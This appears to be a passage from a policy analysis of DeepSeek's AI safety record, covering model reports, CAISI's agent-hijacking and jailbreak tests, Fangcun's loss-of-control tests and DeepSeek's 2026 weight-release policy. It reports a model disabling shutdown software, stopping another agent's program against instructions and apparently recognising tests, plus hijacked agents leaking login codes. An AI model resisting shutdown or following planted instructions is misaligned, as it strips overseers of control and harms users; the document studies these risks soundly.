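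Leike had a competitor with a stronger reputation for safety that wanted to hire him, which a worried DeepSeek researcher seems to lack. He could also count on sympathetic journalists and a large community of safety researchers. State control is therefore only one of several differences between the two countries that could explain why American staff speak out more.

American employees are not entirely free to speak either. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that forbids people to criticise the company.

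A DeepSeek employee's signature on "Pacing the Frontier" would be good evidence that staff can support a foreign call for restraint, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that they can't, since many American researchers did not sign and Chinese staff may not have been invited to.

The views of Chinese staff matter to the American debate about slowing AI development. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The closest DeepSeek's staff have come to a reply is Chen's earlier remark that nobody can really stop AI development. But that was a prediction about competition, and nobody had asked him whether DeepSeek would join an agreement.

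### Why so few employees speak

DeepSeek or government officials may be suppressing the concerns of the company's staff. The travel limits and Liang's anger over the leak would give any employee reason to be careful. Yet no current or former employee is known to have described an order to keep quiet about safety, and Chen's speech is hard to reconcile with a general ban. Former staff could provide the best evidence, especially any who now live abroad. If they describe safety problems that their colleagues in China never mention, fear is probably keeping those colleagues quiet. Suppression becomes less likely if they have nothing to add.

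Another explanation is that most of DeepSeek's researchers are not very worried. Liang did not mention risk in a four-hour meeting, which supports this explanation, but little can be inferred about several hundred employees from one founder's priorities. If employees really control half of their working time, as Liang told investors, those worried about dangerous capabilities could spend some of it on safety research. A list of such projects, including any that DeepSeek decided not to publish, would be better evidence of how common the concern is.

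Staff may also raise concerns privately and get results. The safety tests in *Nature* and the reported frontier risk evaluation show that people inside the company discuss safety. To confirm that objections have any effect, outsiders would need an example of DeepSeek delaying a release or changing a model because an employee objected. American companies rarely publish such examples either.

The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek is a small company that hardly speaks in public about anything. It skipped most major technology conferences in 2025 and did not announce its record funding round. ChinaTalk reports that Liang does not want anyone to glorify individual researchers and that he describes his staff as "regular people" whose strength is teamwork. That attitude would discourage employees from becoming public figures, whatever they wanted to talk about.

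This last explanation fits the public record best, because DeepSeek's staff are also quiet about good news and Liang's own silence began before 2025. It would be less convincing if the company's researchers started giving regular talks about their technical work but still avoided discussing risk. Suppression is still possible, since a company that rarely lets its staff speak would not need a special rule about safety.

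## The V3.2 and V4 releases and the outside tests of them

DeepSeek's staff rarely speak in public, so outsiders must rely mainly on the reports it publishes with its models to learn what it knows about risk. The *Nature* paper was unusual in including a dozen pages of safety tests. DeepSeek released V3.2 eleven weeks later and V4 the following April, and its technical reports again described how the models work and how well they perform, but gave no safety results.

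Outside testers found that attacks easily bypassed DeepSeek's safeguards until at least the spring of 2026. A version of V4.1-Flash released that October behaved better than its predecessors but still sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down.

### The V3.2 report

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is mainly about making the model cheaper to run on long texts and better at working as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of text. V3's post-training had taken about 0.2% of the processor time. Ying and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek neglected safety because it trained its models so cheaply, but by V3.2 it could clearly afford more post-training.

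Most of that spending seems to have gone toward making the model more capable. DeepSeek trained specialist models for writing, general questions, mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work. It used their answers to train V3.2, then finished with a round of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training. "Human alignment" is the closest the report comes to safety. DeepSeek does not define the term, which could refer to tone and helpfulness as much as to refusing dangerous requests.

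The V3.2-Speciale variant may have had even less safety training, because DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data. In that respect it resembles R1-Zero, which had no harmlessness training.

DeepSeek tested V3.2 on about twenty benchmarks and Speciale on problems from four mathematics and programming competitions. None of these tests measures how often the models refuse harmful requests, whether they withstand jailbreaks, or whether they could help with an attack. DeepSeek acknowledges three limitations, all about performance. V3.2 knows less than the best closed models, needs longer answers to match their quality, and does worse on complex tasks.

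DeepSeek's researchers knew that rivals published safety results, since they cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, though only for a technical feature. They also had the questions and jailbreaks used to test R1, and could presumably have rerun them on V3.2 with little effort. Leaving safety out therefore looks like a choice about what belongs in a technical report.

### Whether DeepSeek tested V3.2

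In the week of the release, Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek*, part of Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, that DeepSeek "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing". He based this on finding no mention of such tests in the models' system card, by which he seems to mean the technical report. He added that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results.

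The report supports his claim about what DeepSeek published, but it is less certain whether the company ran any safety tests on V3.2. DeepSeek had reportedly completed a frontier risk evaluation by September, and its staff had run the safety tests reported in *Nature*, but both came before V3.2 was released. The evidence supports saying that DeepSeek released V3.2 without publishing safety tests, but not that it skipped them.

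Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he objected that some future model will be, and that a developer of open-weight models has to discover the danger before release. He gave the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual abuse images of children, and it still circulates even though its distributor eventually withdrew it.

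A developer well behind the leaders cannot simply rely on their tests to show that its own model is safe. Even if OpenAI has found a stronger model's risks manageable, that finding depends on OpenAI's ability to refuse requests, monitor users and ban them, and people who download V3.2 face none of those controls. DeepSeek would also have to test its model to show that it really is weaker in the fields that matter.

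According to Transformer, DeepSeek's silence also strengthens the case for export controls on chips and gives American companies an excuse to cut corners on safety. DeepSeek has struggled to get enough advanced processors, so it has a practical reason not to give supporters of those controls another argument.

### The V4 and V4.1 reports

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more than fifty pages long and very open in most respects. DeepSeek gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the amount of training text, and admits that it does not fully understand why two of its remedies for unstable training work. The paper also covers how well V4-Pro does its users' everyday work. Human judges made a blind comparison of V4-Pro's and Claude Opus 4.6's answers on 30 office tasks. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said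 yes.

None of the report's headings concerns safety, and the evaluations don't test refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's plans cover simpler architecture, faster responses, agents and images, but not misuse.

The account of V4's training adds little. DeepSeek again trained specialist models, then taught V4 to imitate more than ten of them on answers that V4 had started. Its examples of the specialists' fields are mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and it does not say whether any specialist covered safety. During reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, the model being trained also judged its own answers against written criteria. DeepSeek says this made the scoring more robust and reduced the need for human judges. It does not discuss the risk that a model that fails to recognise a dangerous answer when judging may never learn to avoid writing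 it.

According to the report, DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of agents' workspaces at once, with varying degrees of isolation, and records every command and its result. Staff could use those records for safety by searching them for agents that tried to get around restrictions. DeepSeek describes the records as a way to resume interrupted training, trace changes and replay sessions, and does not mention using them for oversight.

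There is less evidence on V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents the model as a much cheaper way to run agents on long tasks. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, DeepSeek kept the same training algorithms, and the substantive changes were all in the data, mainly a large supply of automatically generated agent tasks. Build Fast with AI, a commercial blog, says that DeepSeek's published results for the model include cybersecurity benchmarks. If so, DeepSeek measured a potentially dangerous ability and advertised it as a strength. These sources do not establish whether DeepSeek also reported safety tests for V4.1-Flash.

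| Document | Safety training | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| V3 report, December 2024 | Names a method but not the principles behind it | None of V3's own answers |
| R1 report, January 2025 | Describes a harmlessness stage | None, apart from a side effect on factual questions |
| R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025 | Describes a harmlessness stage | Public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, jailbreaks |
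| V3.2 report, December 2025 | Mentions "human alignment" | None |
| V4 report, April 2026 | No specific account | None |
| V4.1-Flash report, September 2026 | Not established | Not established |

DeepSeek therefore disclosed less about safety after the *Nature* paper, returning to roughly the level before Liang met Xi, as would be expected if it published safety results mainly to satisfy a journal's reviewers. It was as open as ever about architecture and training, so general secrecy remains a poor explanation. Its state shareholder cannot be the cause either, because both reports came out before the June 2026 funding round closed.

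### Where the "12 times" figure comes from

American critics of DeepSeek cite a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that agents built on the company's models are 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI tests AI models for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

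NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, covers DeepSeek's R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

CAISI tested agents for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

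TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives attack success rates for one task: agents based on R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The gap was large in absolute terms as well, though the ratio on this task was closer to nine.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

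CAISI had reasons to want DeepSeek to look bad. Part of its role is to help secure American leadership in AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, which is a political concern as much as a safety one.

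The jailbreak result is still well supported because people with different interests found much the same, including Ying and colleagues in China and DeepSeek itself in *Nature*. The hijacking result lacks this support from DeepSeek, which published no hijacking test in the *Nature* supplement or with V3.2, a model it had built to work as an agent.

CAISI's choice of comparison models also limits what its results can show. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. It cannot have done so for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If it did so for DeepSeek's models, they faced the attacks without their filter, while some American models may have had extra protection. The comparison is still fair for someone who downloads R1. CAISI included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which could have shown how much of the gap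 was due to such protection, but NIST's summary gives only combined figures for the American models. CAISI tested no other Chinese developer's models, so its results cannot show whether DeepSeek's were worse than Alibaba's or Zhipu's.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, repeats CAISI's figure in the present tense, stating that "DeepSeek-based agents" are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. By then, in June 2026, R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had released V3.1, V3.2 and a preview of V4. The newer models may be no better, but CAISI's figure is not evidence of that. The comparison also fits poorly with Remler's argument that governments should measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms instead of comparing them with American ones.

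### Outside tests of V4

CAISI published its evaluation of V4-Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the preview came out. That was fairly quick, though Remler complains that the Commerce Department's assessments of Chinese models have come weeks or months late. The evaluation covers only ability and cost. CAISI reports no tests of hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so its 2025 figure is still its latest.

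CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. If a model's ability exceeds a task's difficulty by *x*, the odds that the model solves the task are e^*x* to 1.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4-Pro's odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

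CAISI estimated from these results that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek puts the gap at three to six months in *DeepSeek-V4*. Each estimate suits the organisation that made it, given CAISI's mission and DeepSeek's marketing. CAISI's seems more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, finding V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

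The cybersecurity result bears most directly on frontier risk. CAISI tested V4 on a subset of 285 difficult hacking challenges and estimated that it could solve 32% of the full set. GPT-5.4 mini also solved 32%, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4 was far from the most capable hacking tool available in April 2026, but OpenAI can monitor people who use GPT-5.4 mini and cut them off, and nobody can do that to people running a downloaded copy of V4.

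An eight-month lag is also less reassuring for V4 than it was for V3.2. Transformer reported that by the time V3.2 came out, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to helping novices develop biological weapons. GPT-5 was already on the market by then. If V4 is about as capable as GPT-5 overall, it may be near the level that worried those companies, though a similar average score does not prove similar skill in biology. DeepSeek has published no test that would show how close V4 is to that level.

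*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reported that V4-Pro refused plainly harmful requests but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing. The refusals suggest that DeepSeek gave V4 some safety training, although its own report on the model does not describe any.

DeepSeek's models thus seem to have remained vulnerable to jailbreaks from R1 to V4, through more than a year of published criticism. DeepSeek may have felt little need to answer outside critics, or it may have tried to fix the problem and failed. It has not said whether it tried.

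### Fangcun's tests of V4.1-Flash

The most informative test of a recent DeepSeek model is by Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It tested the version of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. The fullest press account is a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model, acting as an agent, would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Most of these behaviors involve loss of human control, a risk that DeepSeek had left out of both its September 2025 user guide and its *Nature* tests. In the week after its release, according to Fangcun, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

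The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, access to potentially dangerous tools, or explicit instructions to allow its own shutdown. Reuters gives no scores for the earlier models, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

In runs where the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the software that would shut it down 39% of the time. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

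The drop suggests that the model usually treats a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, like a crashed program, and allows it when told that stopping is acceptable. Fangcun's researchers explain it similarly, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". On this reading, the result is not evidence that the model wants to survive. An operator could remove most of the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions.

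It remains a safety problem, because people may need to stop an agent in a situation that nobody anticipated when writing its instructions. The remaining 2% is also serious despite being small, because in those runs the model acted against a direct order. If shutdown attempts were common, a widely used agent could do this many times a day. However, Reuters does not report the number of runs used to calculate either percentage, and 2% of a small sample could be a single run.

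In another test, which involved a long task, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. This looks like the same fault in a more ordinary setting, and it could happen at a company that runs several agents on one computer.

Fangcun warns that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the true figures for everyday use could be worse than 39% and 2%. They could also be better, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game may disable the shutdown software because nothing seems to be at stake. The comparison with earlier versions is also less certain, since part of the newer model's apparent improvement may come from being better at spotting tests.

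Fangcun used only DeepSeek's public interface, between 4 and 25 October, and says that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. This makes the results more independent but narrower, because Fangcun could not examine a pre-release version or learn what DeepSeek had changed in training. The results describe the model as DeepSeek serves it and do not show how a downloaded copy would behave after someone had retrained it. The testing began 13 days before DeepSeek released the October version. Fangcun may have spent those days on the earlier models it used for comparison, but Reuters does not explain the gap.

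The cause of the improvement is unclear. A state-backed fund had been a voting shareholder since June, so the timing is consistent with pressure from the state. It is equally consistent with pressure from customers, since businesses have little use for an agent that ignores instructions. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### A Chinese critic and a state newspaper

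Reuters calls the Fangcun assessment unusual because a Chinese group publicly examined the safety of a Chinese model. Ying and colleagues had already done so in March 2025, when they published unflattering results on R1 and V3. But the Fangcun assessment covered loss of control, and by October 2026 DeepSeek was far more valuable and had state-backed shareholders.

Official Chinese testers have been less open about which models they tested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the tests found high risks but that most of the reported results do not name the model. The institute recruits companies with the industry alliance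 behind the December 2024 pledge, and it may leave out model names to secure their cooperation. Fangcun could name DeepSeek because it did not need the company's cooperation.

The state-run Global Times also interviewed Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, and its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng. Its article is much gentler in tone than Reuters' report. It emphasises "substantial safety improvements" and says that DeepSeek's model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, without naming those models or giving scores. It mentions that the model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of restrictions, but leaves out the shutdown figures and the warning about test recognition.

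Li told the newspaper that the evaluation "does not mean that we have identified safety problems specific to DeepSeek" and that he hoped to draw attention to problems across the industry. This may be accurate, since any company that trains agents with reinforcement learning could have the same trouble. Dong explained that this training leads models to find strategies their developers did not expect, which can help in a controlled setting but cross human boundaries in a real one. Li may also have chosen his words cautiously because he heads a small company that had just criticised a much more powerful one.

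Fangcun has a commercial interest in the subject. Dong argued that training alone cannot make AI safe and that models also need outside monitoring while they work, and Global Times says that such challenges will guide Fangcun's future products. Li expects demand for third-party testers to grow. Finding faults would help Fangcun justify its services, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with developers who might become its clients. The mixed findings do not obviously serve either interest.

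The interview is good evidence that Chinese authorities tolerated some public discussion of DeepSeek's safety problems, including the danger that agents will escape human control, but weaker evidence that they welcomed such discussion. The article appeared in English, so it was probably aimed at foreigners, and Fangcun finished testing six days after Washington's order against DeepSeek's products became public. An independent report of large improvements was useful to Beijing then, and the newspaper's omissions suggest that the shutdown results were less useful. Chinese-language coverage that included the 39% figure would be stronger evidence that state media are free to criticise a national champion.

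Tolerance of a private tester is also not official oversight. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined the network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. A private group such as Fangcun can do some of that testing, but without early access it must wait until DeepSeek releases the model, and by then people may already have downloaded the weights.

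## The December 2026 policy on withholding model weights

On 3 December 2026, less than six weeks after Fangcun finished its tests, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy in the transparency centre of its website. The summary set out conditions under which the company would build a model but not release the weights. DeepSeek had published the weights of all its main models since V3, and it repeated in the summary that it would stay with open weights.

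National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the policy as an internal framework. DeepSeek wrote the rules and applies them to itself, so it can presumably change them. The policy document is titled as a summary, which suggests a fuller version exists inside the company.

### Four risks and three kinds of test

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Liu Xiaojie (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, DeepSeek argues that AI makes it easier for malicious people to attack computer systems or to design and develop weapons. In DeepSeek's usage, harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception on a large scale to change what people believe or do, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

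In its September 2025 user guide, DeepSeek mentioned none of these four and argued that technology is neutral. It now accepts that some of the danger can come from the model itself. According to Liu Xiaojie, DeepSeek says that risk depends on a model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. For example, a model that can deceive people poses a different risk if it also tends to do so.

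DeepSeek uses three kinds of test, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as how well it scores on hacking challenges. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and Fangcun's finding that V4.1-Flash often disabled shutdown software is a result of this kind. Mitigation tests measure whether the protections around the model work.

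When a model's weights are open, a good propensity result is less reassuring than a low capability score, because anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals much more easily than they can teach it a new skill.

### How the levels work

DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels by comparing it with two sets of models from other companies, one open-weight and the other frontier. Frontier models are the most capable in the world, and their developers mostly offer them only through channels they control, such as a website or an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each risk area, so a model's overall ranking does not decide its level.

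Let *c* be the new model's capability in one area, *o* that of the strongest open-weight reference model, and *f* the frontier level. The model is at L1 if *c* < *o*, at L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*, and at L3 if *c* ≥ *f*. These are the duties that ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and the other press accounts give for each level:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights |
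|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict mitigations, get approval from the ethics committee and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, get the committee's approval, and record internally that a safety margin remains; otherwise keep the weights private |

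In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after its protections and compares it with the level it has decided not to accept. The safety margin is the difference between the two. At L3, DeepSeek therefore withholds the weights by default, but it can overcome that default with its own argument. ITHome and TechNode report that the margin must be "sufficient", while Ifeng reports only that the company must have recorded it. None of them specifies how large it must be.

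If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to Ifeng, it can instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability. Removing a capability is the most difficult option for an open-weight developer, because the removal has to survive retraining by people who want the capability back.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must also test the model in all four areas without the filters of its online service (a guardrail-free evaluation). ITHome lists this duty under L2, but Liu Xiaojie and TechNode both report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. Their version makes more sense, because DeepSeek can't assign even the lowest level without knowing what the unfiltered model can do.

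This rule addresses a weakness that DeepSeek reported in *Nature*, where R1 was far less safe without the service's filter than with it. Under the new policy, DeepSeek should base its decisions about weights on the unfiltered result. But a determined attacker would do more than switch off a filter. The model would still have its trained refusals during the test, and the press accounts mention no test in which DeepSeek retrains a model to remove them, although DeepSeek warned in *Nature* that other people could do so.

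A staged release is also less useful for weights than for an online service, because DeepSeek could change its mind only until it published the weights. It could first offer a model through its own website, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights some months later. Press accounts do not say whether it plans to do this. ITHome's wording is that DeepSeek should "consider" staging, so it could still decide against it.

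DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately from open weights, and the rule on withholding at L3 covers only the weights. The company could therefore keep an L3 model's weights private and still sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs. This would depart from what Liang reportedly told investors in the leaked meeting. DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*, a Turkish account of his remarks, reports him saying that DeepSeek uses the same models internally that it gives the public. The policy gives DeepSeek a safety reason to end that practice, and keeping its best model closed could also be profitable.

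### Placing a V4-class model

Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six to seven months. CAISI estimated eight months for V4-Pro, and DeepSeek claimed three to six. By any of these estimates, a V4-class model is below the frontier overall.

However, DeepSeek's policy calls for a comparison in each area, and hacking has the best public numbers. V4-Pro scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5, which would have left it well short of L3.

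Whether V4-Pro belonged at L1 or L2 depends on how it compared with the best open-weight model at the time. If it was the strongest open-weight hacker when DeepSeek released the preview in April 2026, the policy would have put it at L2 and required a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Kimi K3 was better at hacking, V4-Pro would have been at L1 with the same score when DeepSeek published the full version in August, and DeepSeek would have had fewer duties for that release than for the preview.

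Levels are harder to assign in the other three areas because DeepSeek has not published its own results on biological weapons or manipulation, and general ability is a poor substitute. For example, a model could be average at science but unusually persuasive. DeepSeek would then have to decide how to treat a model at L1 in three areas and L3 in the fourth. The natural reading of the policy is that the strictest level governs the release, since nobody can publish the weights of only the harmless parts of a model.

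### How often L3 would apply

L3 would rarely apply while DeepSeek stays half a year behind. By CAISI's overall scores, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4-Pro's, and DeepSeek would need a very large improvement to close that gap in one release.

A jump in a single area is more plausible. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Kimi K3 took first place on a well-known front-end coding leaderboard within a day of its release, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Front-end coding is not one of DeepSeek's risk areas, but the result shows that an open-weight model can pass the frontier in one skill while its maker remains behind overall. If a DeepSeek model passed the frontier in hacking, L3 would apply, whatever its average score.

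ChinaTalk doubts that DeepSeek would quickly close the gap if the frontier slowed down, because Chinese developers gain much of their speed by following American ones. For instance, they train on the output of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. Without that help, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would also lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. On this view, even an American slowdown would not bring many DeepSeek models to L3.

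L2 would matter more in practice, since it would apply whenever DeepSeek's new flagship leads the other open-weight models in a risk area. DeepSeek's smaller models would usually fall into L1, though they may reach the most people. The Straits Times reported that V4.1-Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on the platform OpenRouter in the week after its October version was released. If V4-Pro or Kimi K3 was stronger in all four areas, V4.1-Flash would have been subject to the lightest requirements despite being the most heavily used model on OpenRouter.

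### A level that falls while the danger stays

Because DeepSeek measures its models against other companies' models, a model's level can fall without any change in the model. Suppose that DeepSeek builds one that solves 50% of CAISI's hacking challenges:

| Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | Level of a model that solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 46% | L3 |
| 32% | 71% | L2 |
| 55% | 71% | L1 |

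The scores of 32%, 46% and 71% are CAISI's figures for V4-Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the 55% is invented. The model can break into the same computers in all three cases, but in the first row DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private unless it could document a safety margin, while in the last row it could publish them after routine evaluations.

The same thing could happen in biology, where the stakes are higher. A model with GPT-5's knowledge of biology would have been at or near L3 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new. By December 2026 frontier models had advanced, so DeepSeek could place an equally knowledgeable model at L2 or L1. But that model would give someone trying to make a pathogen as much help as it would have in August 2025, and without OpenAI's monitoring.

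This also means DeepSeek's competitors partly determine how strict its policy is. Each time Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a stronger model, the threshold for L2 rises, whether or not the company did any testing on that model.

### The case for comparing models with each other

A serious argument for DeepSeek's approach is that the decision to publish weights should depend on how much danger publication adds, given what people can already download. If an equally capable model is available to everyone, another gives an attacker very little. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool without making anyone much safer.

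Let *H*(*x*) be the harm that people could do with an open-weight model of capability *x*, and let *o* be the capability of the best open-weight model already available. If attackers always use the best model available, publishing a model of capability *c* adds no harm when *c* is below *o*, and adds *H*(*c*) − *H*(*o*) when *c* is above *o*. L1 applies when the added harm is zero, and DeepSeek has extra duties when it is positive.

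The frontier threshold has a different justification. If stronger closed models have been in use for half a year, defenders have had that long to find and repair the flaws that a new open-weight model could exploit. This reasoning holds fairly well for software, provided the defenders had access to the stronger models and used them, but less well for biology, because a hospital cannot install protection against a new pathogen the way it installs a software update.

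However, attackers do not always use the best model. A slightly weaker one may be cheaper, run on fewer chips, work better in their language or refuse less. V4.1-Flash was attractive largely because it was cheap, and a low price could also attract a criminal who wants to run thousands of automated attacks. The harm an L1 model adds is then small but not zero.

The larger difficulty is that small steps add up. If open-weight developers publish models of capability *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ, each model adds only the difference between its own *H* and the previous model's. The total is *H*(*x*ₙ) − *H*(*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the capability of the model they started from, and it can be disastrous even if every step is small. DeepSeek's red-line analysis at L2 solves this if the red line marks a fixed amount of harm, because DeepSeek would then stop at some point, however small the next step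 was.

But no account of the policy mentions a red-line analysis at L1. The policy as reported would keep DeepSeek from being the first to publish weights that cross its red line, but if a less careful company did so, DeepSeek could follow with a slightly weaker model that also crossed it. DeepSeek could close this gap by applying the red line at every level. Its general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk may be meant to do this, but none of the reported L1 duties would lead its staff to discover that the risk was unacceptable.

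Capability levels defined relative to a rival's model are also a poor way to judge the risk of loss of control. Whether a model resists shutdown depends on how its developer trained it, and a weak model that resists is more worrying than a strong one that does not. Comparing capabilities doesn't reveal whether a model resists. DeepSeek's propensity tests could fill this gap if a bad result is enough to withhold a model at any capability level.

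### Measuring the frontier

The policy's effect depends on which reference models DeepSeek chooses. It could set the threshold for L3 at the level of the best frontier model in each area, the average of several, or the weakest. On CAISI's hacking scores, the threshold would be 46% with Opus 4.6 as the reference and 71% with GPT-5.5. A model that solved 60% would be at L3 under the first threshold and L2 under the second. DeepSeek would also need a rule for models that are available only to a few customers, since it may have no way to test them.

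DeepSeek can test its own model without filters, but it can test GPT-5.5, a closed model, only through OpenAI's service, where the model may refuse a hacking task that it could do. GPT-5.5's measured score would then be too low, which would make DeepSeek's models appear closer to L3 than they are and the policy stricter. Developers' published scores would avoid this problem where they exist, but they may come from different tests.

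Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the most detailed press account, mentions both groups of reference models but doesn't name any model in either. If DeepSeek published the two lists and the scores, outsiders could work out a new model's level themselves.

### Who approves a release

DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that it has an AI ethics committee, which oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. Liu Xiaojie reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts.

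The committee partly answers the Future of Life Institute, which had found no clear governance structure at DeepSeek six months earlier. It also brings DeepSeek closer to meeting its December 2024 pledge to name someone responsible for safety. But the members who work on safety may be outnumbered by colleagues who want to ship the product. The press accounts do not name the chair, describe how the committee votes, or explain whether it can overrule Liang, who controls the company.

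DeepSeek has also paid Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to assess the systemic risks of V4-Pro. Zhidx reports that Concordia published the assessment on 25 November 2026, eight days before the policy appeared. It is the first outside assessment that DeepSeek is known to have requested, since Fangcun had worked without the company's help. It came more than three months after DeepSeek published the full model's weights, too late to affect that release. No reported part of the policy requires such a review for the next model.

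### How it compares with other frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies tend to follow a common pattern. An annotated framework text that METR (2025), an American non-profit, published to show what European and Californian rules ask of developers gives the main steps. A developer compares its test results with defined tiers of systemic risk, then checks whether its protections are strong enough for the risk it measured. DeepSeek's policy has this basic structure. The details compare as follows:

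| Element | Common practice | DeepSeek's policy, according to press accounts |
|---|---|---|
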